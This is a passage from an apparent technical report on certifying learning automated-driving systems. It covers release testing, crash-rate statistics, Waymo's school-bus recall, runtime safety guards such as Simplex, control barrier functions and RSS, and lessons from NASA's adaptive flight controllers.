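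It also matters which policy a candidate is compared with. Thomas and colleagues base the minimum score on the original policy's performance. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies a bootstrap test to automated driving, and each accepted candidate becomes the policy that the next one has to beat. As long as the test works, each accepted policy must improve on the last. But if the test wrongly accepts a bad policy, the next candidate only has to be better than that one. Testing each candidate against the original as well, as the FDA advises for medical devices, would guard against this.

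### How developers release changes now

Developers of automated cars combine several kinds of test on each centrally retrained version. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists simulation, closed courses and public roads as Waymo's three basic types of testing. Waymo then holds a readiness review. After release, it monitors whether the cars meet the measures on which it based its approval, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). These documents are old, but a recall report that Waymo filed in December 2025 also mentions regular releases, staged deployment and field monitoring.

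Engineers can replay recorded trips and compare the candidate policy's choices with the ones the car made. A replay is accurate only until those choices differ. If the car makes ten decisions a second, about 90% of ten-second merges replay to the end when the candidate disagrees with one decision in 1,000, but only 37% do when it disagrees with one in 100. For the other merges, a simulator has to generate the other drivers' responses after the first disagreement.

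A candidate policy can also run in shadow mode, computing what it would do on real trips while the active policy drives. Shadow mode exposes the candidate to current roadworks and weather without putting anyone at risk, but it can't show what would have happened if the candidate had been driving.

The next step is to give the candidate control of a few cars. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a release process that starts with a fixed set of ordinary and difficult tests, followed by silent running or a small deployment. If warning signs increase, the developer stops the learning, restores the earlier version, restricts where the system operates or asks people to review it.

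A small deployment limits the number of people exposed to a bad update, but it also limits the evidence. Thirty cars driving 200 miles a day cover 42,000 miles in a week. If a fault never appears in that time, engineers can be 95% confident that it occurs less than once every 14,000 miles. That is enough driving to detect frequent faults, such as braking for shadows, but far too little to measure the crash rate.

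### How many miles a comparison takes

Suppose the approved version crashes once per million miles, and the manufacturer wants to show that the new version crashes less than twice as often. The new version drives six million miles and crashes six times. If its true rate were two crashes per million miles, it would average 12 crashes over that distance, and the chance of six or fewer would be 4.6%. Because this is below 5%, the result narrowly rules out the doubled rate at one-sided 95% confidence, where "one-sided" means testing only whether the rate is too high. If the new version had crashed seven times, it would have failed, because the chance of seven or fewer crashes at the doubled rate is 9%.

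The test also rejects many good updates. A version exactly as safe as the approved one has only a 61% chance of passing, which requires six or fewer crashes. Raising that chance to 80% takes nearly ten million miles of driving. Ruling out a 10% increase in crashes, with the same 80% chance of passing, takes about 660 million miles, more than twice the driverless miles Waymo had reported by September 2026.

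The new version has to be in control for all of these miles, because a policy that runs without controlling the car cannot crash it. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, covers six million miles in ten days, while thirty cars would take nearly three years. Developers must therefore either put most of the fleet on a new version before they can learn whether it crashes slightly more often, or rely on more frequent warning signs such as hard braking and traffic violations.

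### Waymo's school-bus recall

In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo robotaxi driving around a stopped school bus (WBHM, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, citing media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The driving software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

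The old feature had not caused this behaviour before the update. A limit on average policy deviation could easily have missed the change, because cars rarely meet a stopped school bus. A limit on the policy ratio in every situation would have been more likely to catch it, provided the earlier version almost never set off too soon. Silent running might also have worked, because the old version would have stopped for the bus and engineers could have seen the new one commanding the car to leave. But the cars would have had to meet enough school buses, and someone would have had to flag that disagreement as dangerous.

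Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. Its monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to issue a fix outside the normal release schedule. Waymo validated the fix and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. The update stopped the software from prioritising moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus, and made other improvements to its behaviour around school buses. On 2 December, after the fix was in place, Waymo decided on a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

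Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions. Records from the school district in Austin, Texas, suggest a wider problem. The district documented 19 violations in a letter requesting that the cars stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times, and Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo about the letter. *Waymo school buses probe*, from techyes, reports that at least five of the violations came after Waymo said it had issued a fix. It also reports that Waymo refused the request, by the district's account, and that the district described another violation on 1 December.

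Some of the violations in early November may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but that doesn't explain the one on 1 December. Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that by January the district had counted 20 violations that school year. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Waymo's figure of 12, because the district counted every violation it knew of, while Waymo counted citations it attributed to one software fault.

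In a case on 12 January 2026, the immediate cause was instead a remote assistant's error. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked an assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. A test of the driving software alone could miss this failure, because the software stopped correctly and then acted on a wrong answer.

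In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified occurred after the fix was complete (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo says its cars have received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

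The update may have helped a great deal without solving the problem, even if most of the violations came after it. The fault was widespread for about two months before the fix, and NHTSA had about a year of incidents after it. At a constant monthly rate, about 86% of the violations would have come after the fix, ignoring school holidays and changes in fleet size. If the share was instead 60%, the monthly rate fell by three-quarters. Judging the update properly requires the number of encounters with stopped school buses before and after it, and the cause of each violation.

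For other faults in 2026, Waymo restricted driving while it prepared a permanent repair. After cars drove into standing water, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to an NHTSA recall notice. Another NHTSA notice describes restrictions on motorway driving after cars entered closed construction zones. Such restrictions take effect quickly and don't require a new driving policy that might have faults of its own. The Austin district had asked for similar restrictions around schools.

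Later in November 2026, days after California barred its cars from motorways, Waymo issued two more recalls over closed motorway lanes and manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Even with central releases and known version numbers, Waymo and its regulator are still finding important faults on public roads.

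### Safety cases that follow the evidence

A safety case for the August release would presumably have included the claim that the car stays stopped for a school bus until the bus's signals are off. The incident on 22 September contradicted that claim. Several research groups want software to link such events to the safety case automatically, so that its argument isn't still based on evidence that no longer holds.

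*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring the assumptions behind each claim. If an assumption fails, or confidence in a claim drops below a set level such as 0.95, the system reopens the claim for review. After a software change, it sorts claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and engineers decide which evidence to replace first. For the school buses, a reopened claim could also have triggered a temporary ban on driving near schools.

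Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part of their proposal used during design, not the monitoring or the response to later changes. Their software rewrites the safety argument when results from one verification tool change, but engineers must link results from a second tool by hand. They demonstrated the software on an imagined robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store.

An earlier project at a US Navy laboratory did test automatic replacement. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes an image classifier that keeps one set of parameters in reserve while another continues to learn. The new set replaces the old if it meets the safety and performance standards and the old set either fails them or performs worse. The system can require a person to approve each replacement, but the operator can switch this requirement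 off.

Goodman and colleagues tested the system on pictures of rotated digits. Retraining helped when the rotation changed slowly but made no significant difference when it changed quickly. In service, the correct answers wouldn't be available, so the system has to estimate its accuracy from its own confidence. This is a serious weakness for a car, which can have high confidence in a wrong judgement about whether a lorry driver has seen it. The team left experiments on certification for later.

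*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of tools for managing AI in service. It also found that many studies only propose a design or build a prototype, and fewer test one under realistic working conditions. Some of the tools can automatically block an update that misses a safety threshold or whose origin can't be traced. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still lists certifying a system throughout its life and combining different kinds of evidence as open research problems.

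Wang and colleagues, who address automatic recertification most directly, review systems built around world models, which are learned models that predict the consequences of actions. They found that direct evidence for automatically recertifying such systems as they continuously update "remains sparse". Studies have shown that these systems can adapt successfully, but Wang and colleagues point out that successful adaptation doesn't establish that an earlier safety claim still holds. For example, a new perception component can make the old uncertainty estimates wrong, and a safety filter that relies on those estimates may then fail even if its own code hasn't changed.

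## Runtime guards that limit actions instead of the policy

The methods so far limit or test the learner's policy. A runtime guard is a separate component that checks the learner's actions while the car is driving and replaces any unsafe ones. Engineers certify the guard once and keep it fixed, and the learner's policy can then change every night.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that a guard works the same way for any controller because it checks only the vehicle's state and the proposed action. Engineers therefore don't have to verify the guard again when the controller changes. The controller can even be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn in an F-16, which dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000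 feet above the ground. Its designers had needed to predict only whether the aircraft could still avoid the ground, not how the pilot would behave.

### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

The classic guard is Simplex, Rushby's preferred design for adaptive flight control. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) presented it in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* as a way to upgrade a control system while it is running, and demonstrated it on a semiconductor manufacturing process.

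*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program reorder the list without changing any item, then check in one pass whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

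Driving has no such check, because nobody can say whether a steering command is "correct". Simplex instead checks whether the car could still be rescued afterwards. It has three parts:

- a simple backup controller that engineers have verified
- a monitor that tracks the car's state
- a switching rule that decides which controller drives.

Let R be a set of safe states from which the backup can always keep the car in R. If every state that could follow the learner's action is in R, the car carries out the action. Otherwise the backup takes over. A car that starts in R therefore never leaves it, whatever the learner proposes.

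R excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which has not hit anything but is certain to. Engineers can calculate R in advance or check for danger as the car drives. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) uses the second method. Its software calculates the region the car could soon reach and switches to the backup if that region overlaps an obstacle or the region another vehicle could reach.

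Later versions relax other parts of the design. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup, so the backup can be a neural network. Traditionally, the backup stayed in control permanently after a switch, so one bad action would end the learner's part in the trip. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) described a version that retrains the learner during operation and can give it control again.

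Simplex is still the usual starting point. Zheng and colleagues build their 2026 scheme for operating learned controllers around it. But *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies it to two systems with learned components, notes that engineers must design a new switching rule for each use.

### The aviation standard built on it

The standards body ASTM turned the idea into an industry standard, F3269, in 2017. The 2021 revision, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, is mainly for drones containing software not developed to normal aviation standards, including machine learning. It surrounds that software with four assured components: an input manager to check the data, a safety monitor to detect misbehaviour, one or more recovery functions that can take over, and a switch that connects either the original software or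 a recovery function, depending on which the monitor selects.

The designer sets two limits. The outer one marks the edge of safe behaviour, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole system. Crossing the inner one triggers a recovery. The margin between them must be wide enough for the system to detect the problem, switch and recover before it reaches the outer limit, but a wider margin makes false alarms more likely. ASTM advises designers to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate and to prevent rapid switching back and forth.

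The designer must also calculate the system's coverage:

coverage = (conditions in which some monitor works) ∩ (conditions in which some recovery function works).

If a drone's monitor works in fog but its landing routine does not, the drone may not rely on the guard in fog. A car's operational design domain describes where the whole system should work but not where its guard does, so adding the guard's operating conditions would be useful.

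The 2021 revision lets developers upgrade the unassured software after certification with as few changes to the approval as possible. This is much closer to what a learning car needs than UN Regulation No. 156 is. However, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the guard must meet the same assurance level as the function it protects, so a guard for safety-critical steering must meet the highest level. Assuring the guard still takes less work because it is smaller than the main function. ASTM also warns against using a guard to make up for a badly designed main function.

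### Shields built from written rules

Simplex hands over the whole task, whereas a shield removes only the unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields for learning agents. Engineers write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. For example, a rule might require that an opened valve stay open for at least three seconds. Engineers also supply a coarse model of how the surroundings can behave.

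Software then treats driving as a game in which the surroundings always make the worst move the model allows. It marks every state from which the surroundings could force the car to break a rule, and the shield keeps the car out of those states. A car heading for a cliff therefore brakes long before the edge. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions or correct any unsafe action the learner chooses. Both methods protect the car from the first day of learning.

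The shield's usefulness depends on its model of the surroundings. If the model assumes that the driver behind can accelerate without limit, no merge counts as safe and the car never leaves the slip road. If it assumes that this driver always brakes, the shield allows merges that are safe only if the driver does brake.

### The smallest safe correction

A control barrier function is better suited to continuous actions such as acceleration. It is a function h of the car's state that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. The guard lets h fall, but more and more slowly as the car nears the edge. At each step it solves a small optimisation problem:

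minimise (a − a_L)²  subject to  dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where a_L is the acceleration the learner proposes, a is the one the car carries out, and α sets how quickly the car may approach the edge.

Suppose the rule is to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. Then h = g − 1.8v, where g is the gap in metres and v the car's speed. At 20 m/s, with the car in front doing 18 m/s and a gap of 40 m, h is 4. With α = 0.5 per second, the condition becomes −2 − 1.8a ≥ −2, so the acceleration a can be at most 0. If the learner outputs 1 m/s², the guard reduces it to 0. With a gap of 49 m, the limit would be 2.5 m/s², and the guard would leave the learner's output unchanged.

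*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) applies the method to simulated cruise control and lane keeping. The controller must always satisfy the safety condition, and it relaxes goals such as reaching the desired speed when they conflict with that condition.

The guarantee fails if the car cannot deliver the acceleration the formula requires. If the car in front has slowed to 5 m/s and h is already 0, the guard must brake at 8.3 m/s². A car that can brake at only 4 m/s² will break the rule, so h has to account for the car's braking limit from the start.

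Even then, the brakes may not behave as the engineers assumed. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, tested a barrier function on a full-size truck, which they describe as the first such experiment on an automotive system. The design was safe in simulation, but the real truck violated the safety condition when the vehicle ahead braked harshly, because the model left out some effects in the braking system. After they measured the discrepancy and added a margin for it, the truck braked early and hard enough. This is encouraging, but they found the problem with a mathematically proven guard only by testing it on a real vehicle.

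### When the learner wants to follow at 30 metres

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, includes a following distance that takes braking into account. It is the smallest gap that prevents a collision if the car in front brakes as hard as it can and the car behind responds late:

d = vτ + ½Aτ² + (v + Aτ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B).

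Here v and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, τ is the response time, A is the rear car's maximum acceleration before it responds, b is the minimum braking it then applies, and B is the front car's maximum braking.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with τ = 0.5 s, A = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s². During the response time the rear car covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs another 55.1 m to stop, while the front car stops in 25 m. The required gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 m.

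Suppose the learner has found that following at 30 m discourages other drivers from cutting in. As the car closes up from 50 m, the guard doesn't change the learner's actions until the next one would make the gap too short. Then it reduces the acceleration or brakes, and the car settles at about 40.4 m, even if the learner keeps aiming for 30 m. If another driver cuts in and leaves 30 m, the guard brakes until the gap is long enough again.

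Without the guard, the rear car would crash if the car in front made a full emergency stop. With a 30 m gap, the rear car would have 44.75 m left to brake after its response time and would hit the stationary car at about 9 m/s, or 20 miles per hour.

The required gap depends heavily on the assumed braking, so a regulator who certifies the guard is in effect certifying those braking values. If the rear car can guarantee 6 m/s² instead of 4, the required gap falls to 22 m and the guard allows the learner's 30 m. If a wet road cuts the rear car's braking to 3 m/s² while the front car can still brake at 8, the required gap rises to about 59 m.

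They also matter for merging. At 20 m/s, a two-second gap is 40 m long. If the guard required 40.4 m in front of the car after a merge, it would block every short-gap merge at that speed, including those the approved policy sometimes makes. The guard would protect the fleet from the learner's new habit, but the fleet would no longer drive like the one the regulator approved, and some cars might reach the end of the slip road before they could merge.

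### Learning behind a guard

A guard also changes what the learner learns. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, studied this early on. Their guard compares the learner's proposed action with what a backup policy would do. It steps in when

Q(s, a) − Q(s, backup) > η,

where Q estimates the chance of an eventual failure if the car takes the action once and then follows the backup. The left side is the cost advantage from the performance difference lemma. If the estimates are accurate, the lemma limits the extra risk of the guarded system, compared with the backup alone, to η/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, keeping that below 0.1 in a million requires an η of one in a billion. Estimates of collision risk are nowhere near that precise, although a guard with η = 0 and a cautious Q avoids the problem.

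When the guard overrides an action, the training algorithm records the trip as ending there with a penalty. The learner therefore tends to stop proposing such actions, and the final policy may be safe even without the guard.

Wagener and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots. One earned reward for circling quickly but had to stay in an area narrower than the circle. The other earned reward for running forwards but had to keep part of its body within a range of heights. Guarded learning caused far fewer violations during training than methods such as constrained policy optimization, and for the running robot the difference was orders of magnitude. The final policies still earned competitive rewards.

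A policy trained without violations under a guard can still be unsafe once the guard is removed. For the running robot, a guard based on a simple height prediction allowed no violations in training, but the finished policy was consistently unsafe without it. Wagener and colleagues think this guard probably rejected every action in some states, so the learner could not find an acceptable one. Guards that predicted several steps ahead produced policies that were safe on their own.

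### Why cars are harder to guard than aircraft

The F-16's guard could rely on the aircraft's measured motion and the terrain below. A car's guard needs the positions of other road users, which usually come from large neural networks. If the networks overestimate the gap in the RSS example by 5 m, the car follows at 35.4 m, and an emergency stop ends in a collision at about 6 m/s. If they miss the car in front altogether, the guard doesn't enforce any following distance.

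Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, argue that this makes an ordinary guard unlikely to be enough for a car. A good guard should be verifiable (simple enough to prove correct), tolerant (it doesn't brake on a clear motorway) and sensitive (it prevents collisions across a wide range of normal conditions). They think a conventional guard can have any two of these properties but not all three.

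Their example is lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, in falling snow. A simple guard could brake when a certain share of the pulses return from nearby. If that share is 10%, snowflakes will stop the car on an empty road, and the guard will still miss a motorcycle that blocks less than 10% of the view. If the share is 90%, the guard will avoid most false alarms but miss far more obstacles. Software that can tell snow from motorcycles would solve this, but it would be too complex to verify. Jackson and colleagues apply the same scheme to existing systems. Automatic emergency braking may act too late to prevent a crash. RSS can be both tolerant and sensitive because it uses the car's full perception system, but this also makes it unlikely to be verifiable.

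The argument is persuasive about what a guard can prove, but less so about whether it is useful. As Jackson and colleagues accept, a guard that prevents only some collisions is still worth having. But it isn't enough for a safety case by itself, and a regulator who lets the policy change freely behind it would be relying on the guard alone.

### Making the learner supply the evidence

Jackson and colleagues' alternative, certified control, relies on checking an answer often being easier than finding it. The main software must send the guard its proposed action, along with selected sensor readings that show the action is safe. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the main software can choose among them but cannot invent any. Jackson and colleagues call the action and its readings a certificate, although it supports a single action rather than a policy.

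To keep driving through snow, for example, the main software removes the lidar points it classifies as snowflakes and sends the rest to the guard. The guard checks that every remaining point is beyond the car's stopping distance, that the points span the whole lane, and that the gaps between them are small. If the software has misclassified an obstacle as snow, removing its points leaves too large a gap, and the guard rejects the action.

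The team tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The guard accepted a clear path through the confetti. When the researchers made the main software ignore the cables, the guard blocked the car from continuing. The team proved by hand that the guard's 32 lines of code were correct. The software that prepared the evidence had 2,162 lines.

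The method cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, because both leave the same hole in the points. It can miss a tall but very thin object that fits between the points. A fault in the main software can cause unnecessary braking, which may be dangerous in fast traffic. The design also requires software that can produce justifications for its actions, which excludes a single network that turns camera images directly into steering.

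Merging raises a further problem because the safety of a short-gap merge depends on whether the driver behind will brake. Lidar points can show that the gap is empty now, but no sensor reading proves that the driver will brake. The guard would have to assume a braking rate, as RSS does, and that assumption would need its own evidence.

### Rules nobody wrote, and faults the guard hides

Even with perfect perception, a guard enforces only the rules it contains. Waymo's August 2025 release made cars drive past stopped school buses. A following-distance guard would not have stopped them, because the cars were not too close to anything. A rule against passing a bus with its signals on would have helped, but engineers would have had to anticipate the need for it. Even that rule might have failed in the January 2026 case if the guard had accepted the remote assistant's wrong answer.

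A guard can also hide the fact that a policy is getting worse. Suppose the guard stops 99% of dangerous merges, and the learner's dangerous proposals rise from 1 in 10,000 merges to 1 in 1,000. In the change plan's fleet, which makes 40,000 merges a day, dangerous merges that get past the guard would rise from one every 25 days to one every two and a half days. This increase would take weeks to appear in collision reports, but it would appear in the guard's log on the first day, as a jump from about 4 interventions a day to about 40. Regulators should therefore require manufacturers to report interventions as well as crashes.

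A fall in interventions is harder to interpret, because the learner may have become safer or may have learned dangerous actions that the guard doesn't detect. Training that penalises interventions rewards both outcomes equally.

### Combining a guard with a deviation limit

A guard and a deviation limit fail in different cases. The table compares a guard that enforces the RSS following distance with a cap on the policy ratio that applies in every situation.

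| Problem | Guard | Deviation limit |
|---|---|---|
| The car learns to follow at 30 m | Prevents it | Prevents it only if the approved policy almost never did this |
| The car learns to pass stopped school buses | No help without a rule about buses | Keeps it rare if the approved policy almost never did this |
| The approved policy itself follows too closely | Corrects it | Preserves the fault |
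| Drivers in front start braking harder | Still works, up to 8 m/s² | The bound no longer holds |
| The cameras miss a motorcycle | No help | Limits how much more often this leads to a crash than in the approval tests, if traffic is unchanged |

The multiplicative bound also applies to a car with a fixed guard. Such a guard responds to a given state and proposed action in the same way whichever policy proposed the action, so we can treat the guard as part of the car's environment. If the approval tests ran with the guard on, the guarded car's failure rate is at most ρᴴ times the tested rate, including failures of the guard itself.

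Limiting how far the learner can deviate from the approved policy addresses the weakest point in the case for certifying only the guard. Engineers can prove that the guard's code is correct for any policy, but the failure rate they measure for its perception depends on the situations a particular policy leads the car into. A learner that deviates far from the approved policy may spend much more time in situations where the guard's perception is poor. A deviation limit restricts how much more likely those situations can become.

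Over the 600 decisions in a minute of driving, a ratio cap loose enough to be useful guarantees almost nothing, because the change it allows compounds quickly. The guard avoids this problem by checking each decision separately. A manufacturer could therefore apply the ratio cap to the few decisions about which gap to take, and use the guard to enforce the following distance at every step.

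## When the approved policy does not fit the situation

A deviation limit keeps a car close to behaviour that passed its tests, but that behaviour is safe only where the assumptions behind the tests still hold. Let p be the probability that the approved policy takes the safest action in some situation. If the policy ratio is capped at ρ, as in SPoRt, an adapted car takes that action with probability at most ρp, so it does something less safe with probability at least 1 − ρp. The cap has almost no effect on safety when p is close to 1, but when p is close to 0 it makes the car take a less safe action almost every time.

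### Black ice beyond a bend

Suppose a car comes round a bend at 20 m/s and finds a stationary queue 60 m ahead. It can brake in its lane, or steer onto a gravel verge and brake there. On a dry road it brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 25 m. On black ice, which the approval tests did not cover, it brakes at only 1 m/s² and would need 200 m. On the gravel it can still brake at 4 m/s² and stop in 50 m, but there may be a post or a pedestrian there. The collision probabilities below are invented.

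| Road | Brake in lane | Steer onto the verge |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1 in a million | 1% |
| Black ice | 95% | 10% |

The approved policy steers onto the verge with probability 0.001. A cap of 1.5 lets an adapted policy raise that to 0.0015, which lowers the chance of a collision on ice from 94.92% to 94.87%. Always steering onto the verge would lower it to 10%. For the car to choose the verge nine times in ten, ρ would have to be 900, and if the approved policy never used the verge, no finite cap would be high enough. SafeAdapt's box could be just as strict, because if engineers had labelled leaving the road as unsafe, every policy in the box would keep the car on the ice.

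A regulator can't just drop the cap, though, because it prevents collisions on the dry road. A car that learned to use the verge nine times in ten there would collide in about 0.9% of these encounters, roughly 800 times the approved policy's rate.

If the car's sensors cannot distinguish the two roads, any policy has to treat them the same way. With these figures, the verge is the better choice once the probability of ice exceeds about 1.2%. If the car has just detected wheel slip, ice is much more likely than that, but the cap stays the same.

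A limit on average deviation would allow the rescue, because icy bends are rare and barely affect the average. But it would allow the dangerous merge beside the lorry for the same reason.

### The crash of the X-15-3

NASA has been flying controllers that adapt to changed conditions since the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968. One of the three X-15s, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. It adjusted its own gains, the numbers that set how strongly the control surfaces respond. According to Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, the controller kept raising the gains until it detected signs of instability. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 as good as or better than the versions with fixed gains. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) also reports high reliability and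 better handling on re-entry.

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the 65th flight of the X-15-3, flown by Major Michael Adams on 15 November 1967. A minute after launch, arcing in the motor of a wing-tip experiment began to disturb the aircraft's electrical system. The arcing continued for nearly three minutes. Managers had not required environmental testing of the experiment because they did not consider it critical to flight. Adams reported warning lights and the loss of two dampers, while ground control kept telling him that he looked good. The aircraft drifted sideways and went into a spin.

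The X-15 came out of the spin about half a minute later, upside down in a steep dive. Seven seconds after that, the adaptive controller started swinging the control surfaces between their limits as fast as they could move. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew aboard a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

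Adaptation was only one of several causes of the crash. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical disturbance started the sequence and that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it. But they attribute the aircraft's destruction to the loads from the controller's oscillation. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. Adams was supposed to switch it off when he took manual control, which would probably have prevented the oscillation, but the evidence indicates he forgot. He was extremely busy, and his main instrument had two modes that were easy to confuse.

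A safety case for an adaptive car would have to cover both a fault elsewhere that pushes the learner outside its tested range and a fallback that depends on somebody remembering to use it. NASA did not give up on adaptive control, and the system planned for its Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15's design, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

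### Neural networks on a damaged F-15

In 2006 NASA began testing a neural network on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. The network added corrections to an ordinary controller's commands whenever the aircraft stopped responding as a reference model predicted, without needing a diagnosis of the fault. Software simulated damage by freezing the left stabilator, a tail surface that controls both pitch and roll. A pitch command then produced only half the expected pitching force and also rolled the aircraft.

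The engineers limited the adaptation by capping the size of each of the network's weights and by allowing a weight to change only when the error exceeded a threshold. They set the thresholds at 120% of the errors seen in simulated manoeuvres with a healthy aircraft, so that the network would not keep adjusting to trivial errors.

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, reports no consistent improvement in handling with adaptation. Two pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10. With adaptation, pitch control generally improved, but one pilot experienced a rolling oscillation and rated roll control 7 in two of three tests. The other pilot did not have this problem. Without adaptation, the second pilot's rating for precise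 tracking had already improved from 5 to 3 between the first and second attempts, apparently because the pilot was also learning to fly the damaged aircraft.

The network did not correct the oscillation because the roll errors stayed below the threshold, so one roll weight hardly changed. Later analysis showed that increasing this weight from 0.15 to its limit of 0.5 would have restored normal handling.

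The redesigned version used different inputs, simpler thresholds and slower learning during violent manoeuvres. The original network received a signal closely related to the error it was trying to correct, which made some weights grow in one direction. Burken, Hanson and colleagues report in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that the average rating for precise tracking with the jammed stabilator was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the first network and 3 with the redesign. The largest error in roll rate fell from about 14 degrees per second without adaptation to 7 with the redesign. The averages come from very few ratings, but they suggest that adaptation can help, depending on the details of the design.

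In another series of flights, engineers made the F-15 less stable by changing how the small wings near its nose responded. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports the phase margin, which is how much extra lag the control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. The clearest benefit in the F-15 tests came in the most severe case flown with adaptation, where the margin was 46.3 degrees, compared with 17.4 without it.

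However, the weights kept changing when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre. These changes reduced the stability margin at high frequencies and could eventually have set off vibrations in the airframe. One pitch weight reached its limit of 0.5 in magnitude, as it had in the jammed-stabilator flights, where Bosworth and Williams-Hayes thought a higher limit might have allowed better pitch control. The same limit may therefore have hindered recovery from one kind of damage and usefully restrained drift after another. Engineers could tell which effect the limit had only by analysing the flights afterwards.

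### Two seconds of misleading data

NASA's next experiments used much simpler adaptive controllers on a modified F/A-18, partly because simpler software is easier to verify. In *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues compared three adaptive designs with a fixed controller. The simplest in effect adjusted one number for pitch and one for roll. The engineers imposed a "do no harm" requirement that adaptation should not noticeably worsen the handling of a healthy aircraft. The most complex design failed it, with a pilot rating that design 5 and the fixed controller 2, where lower is better.

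With simulated damage, the three designs made it easier to bring the aircraft onto a target but helped much less with keeping it there. The simplest design gave modest improvements without significant side effects.

The most instructive failure involved the middle design, after software had removed the aircraft's natural resistance to rolling. The controller had found almost exactly the right correction when the aircraft flew too close behind another, and swirling air from the other aircraft's wingtip pushed steadily on one side. The controller adjusted its correction as if the damage had caused this push. Within a few seconds, the correction fell to zero and then grew to the same size in the opposite direction. This roughly doubled the effect of the damage and set off a severe oscillation.

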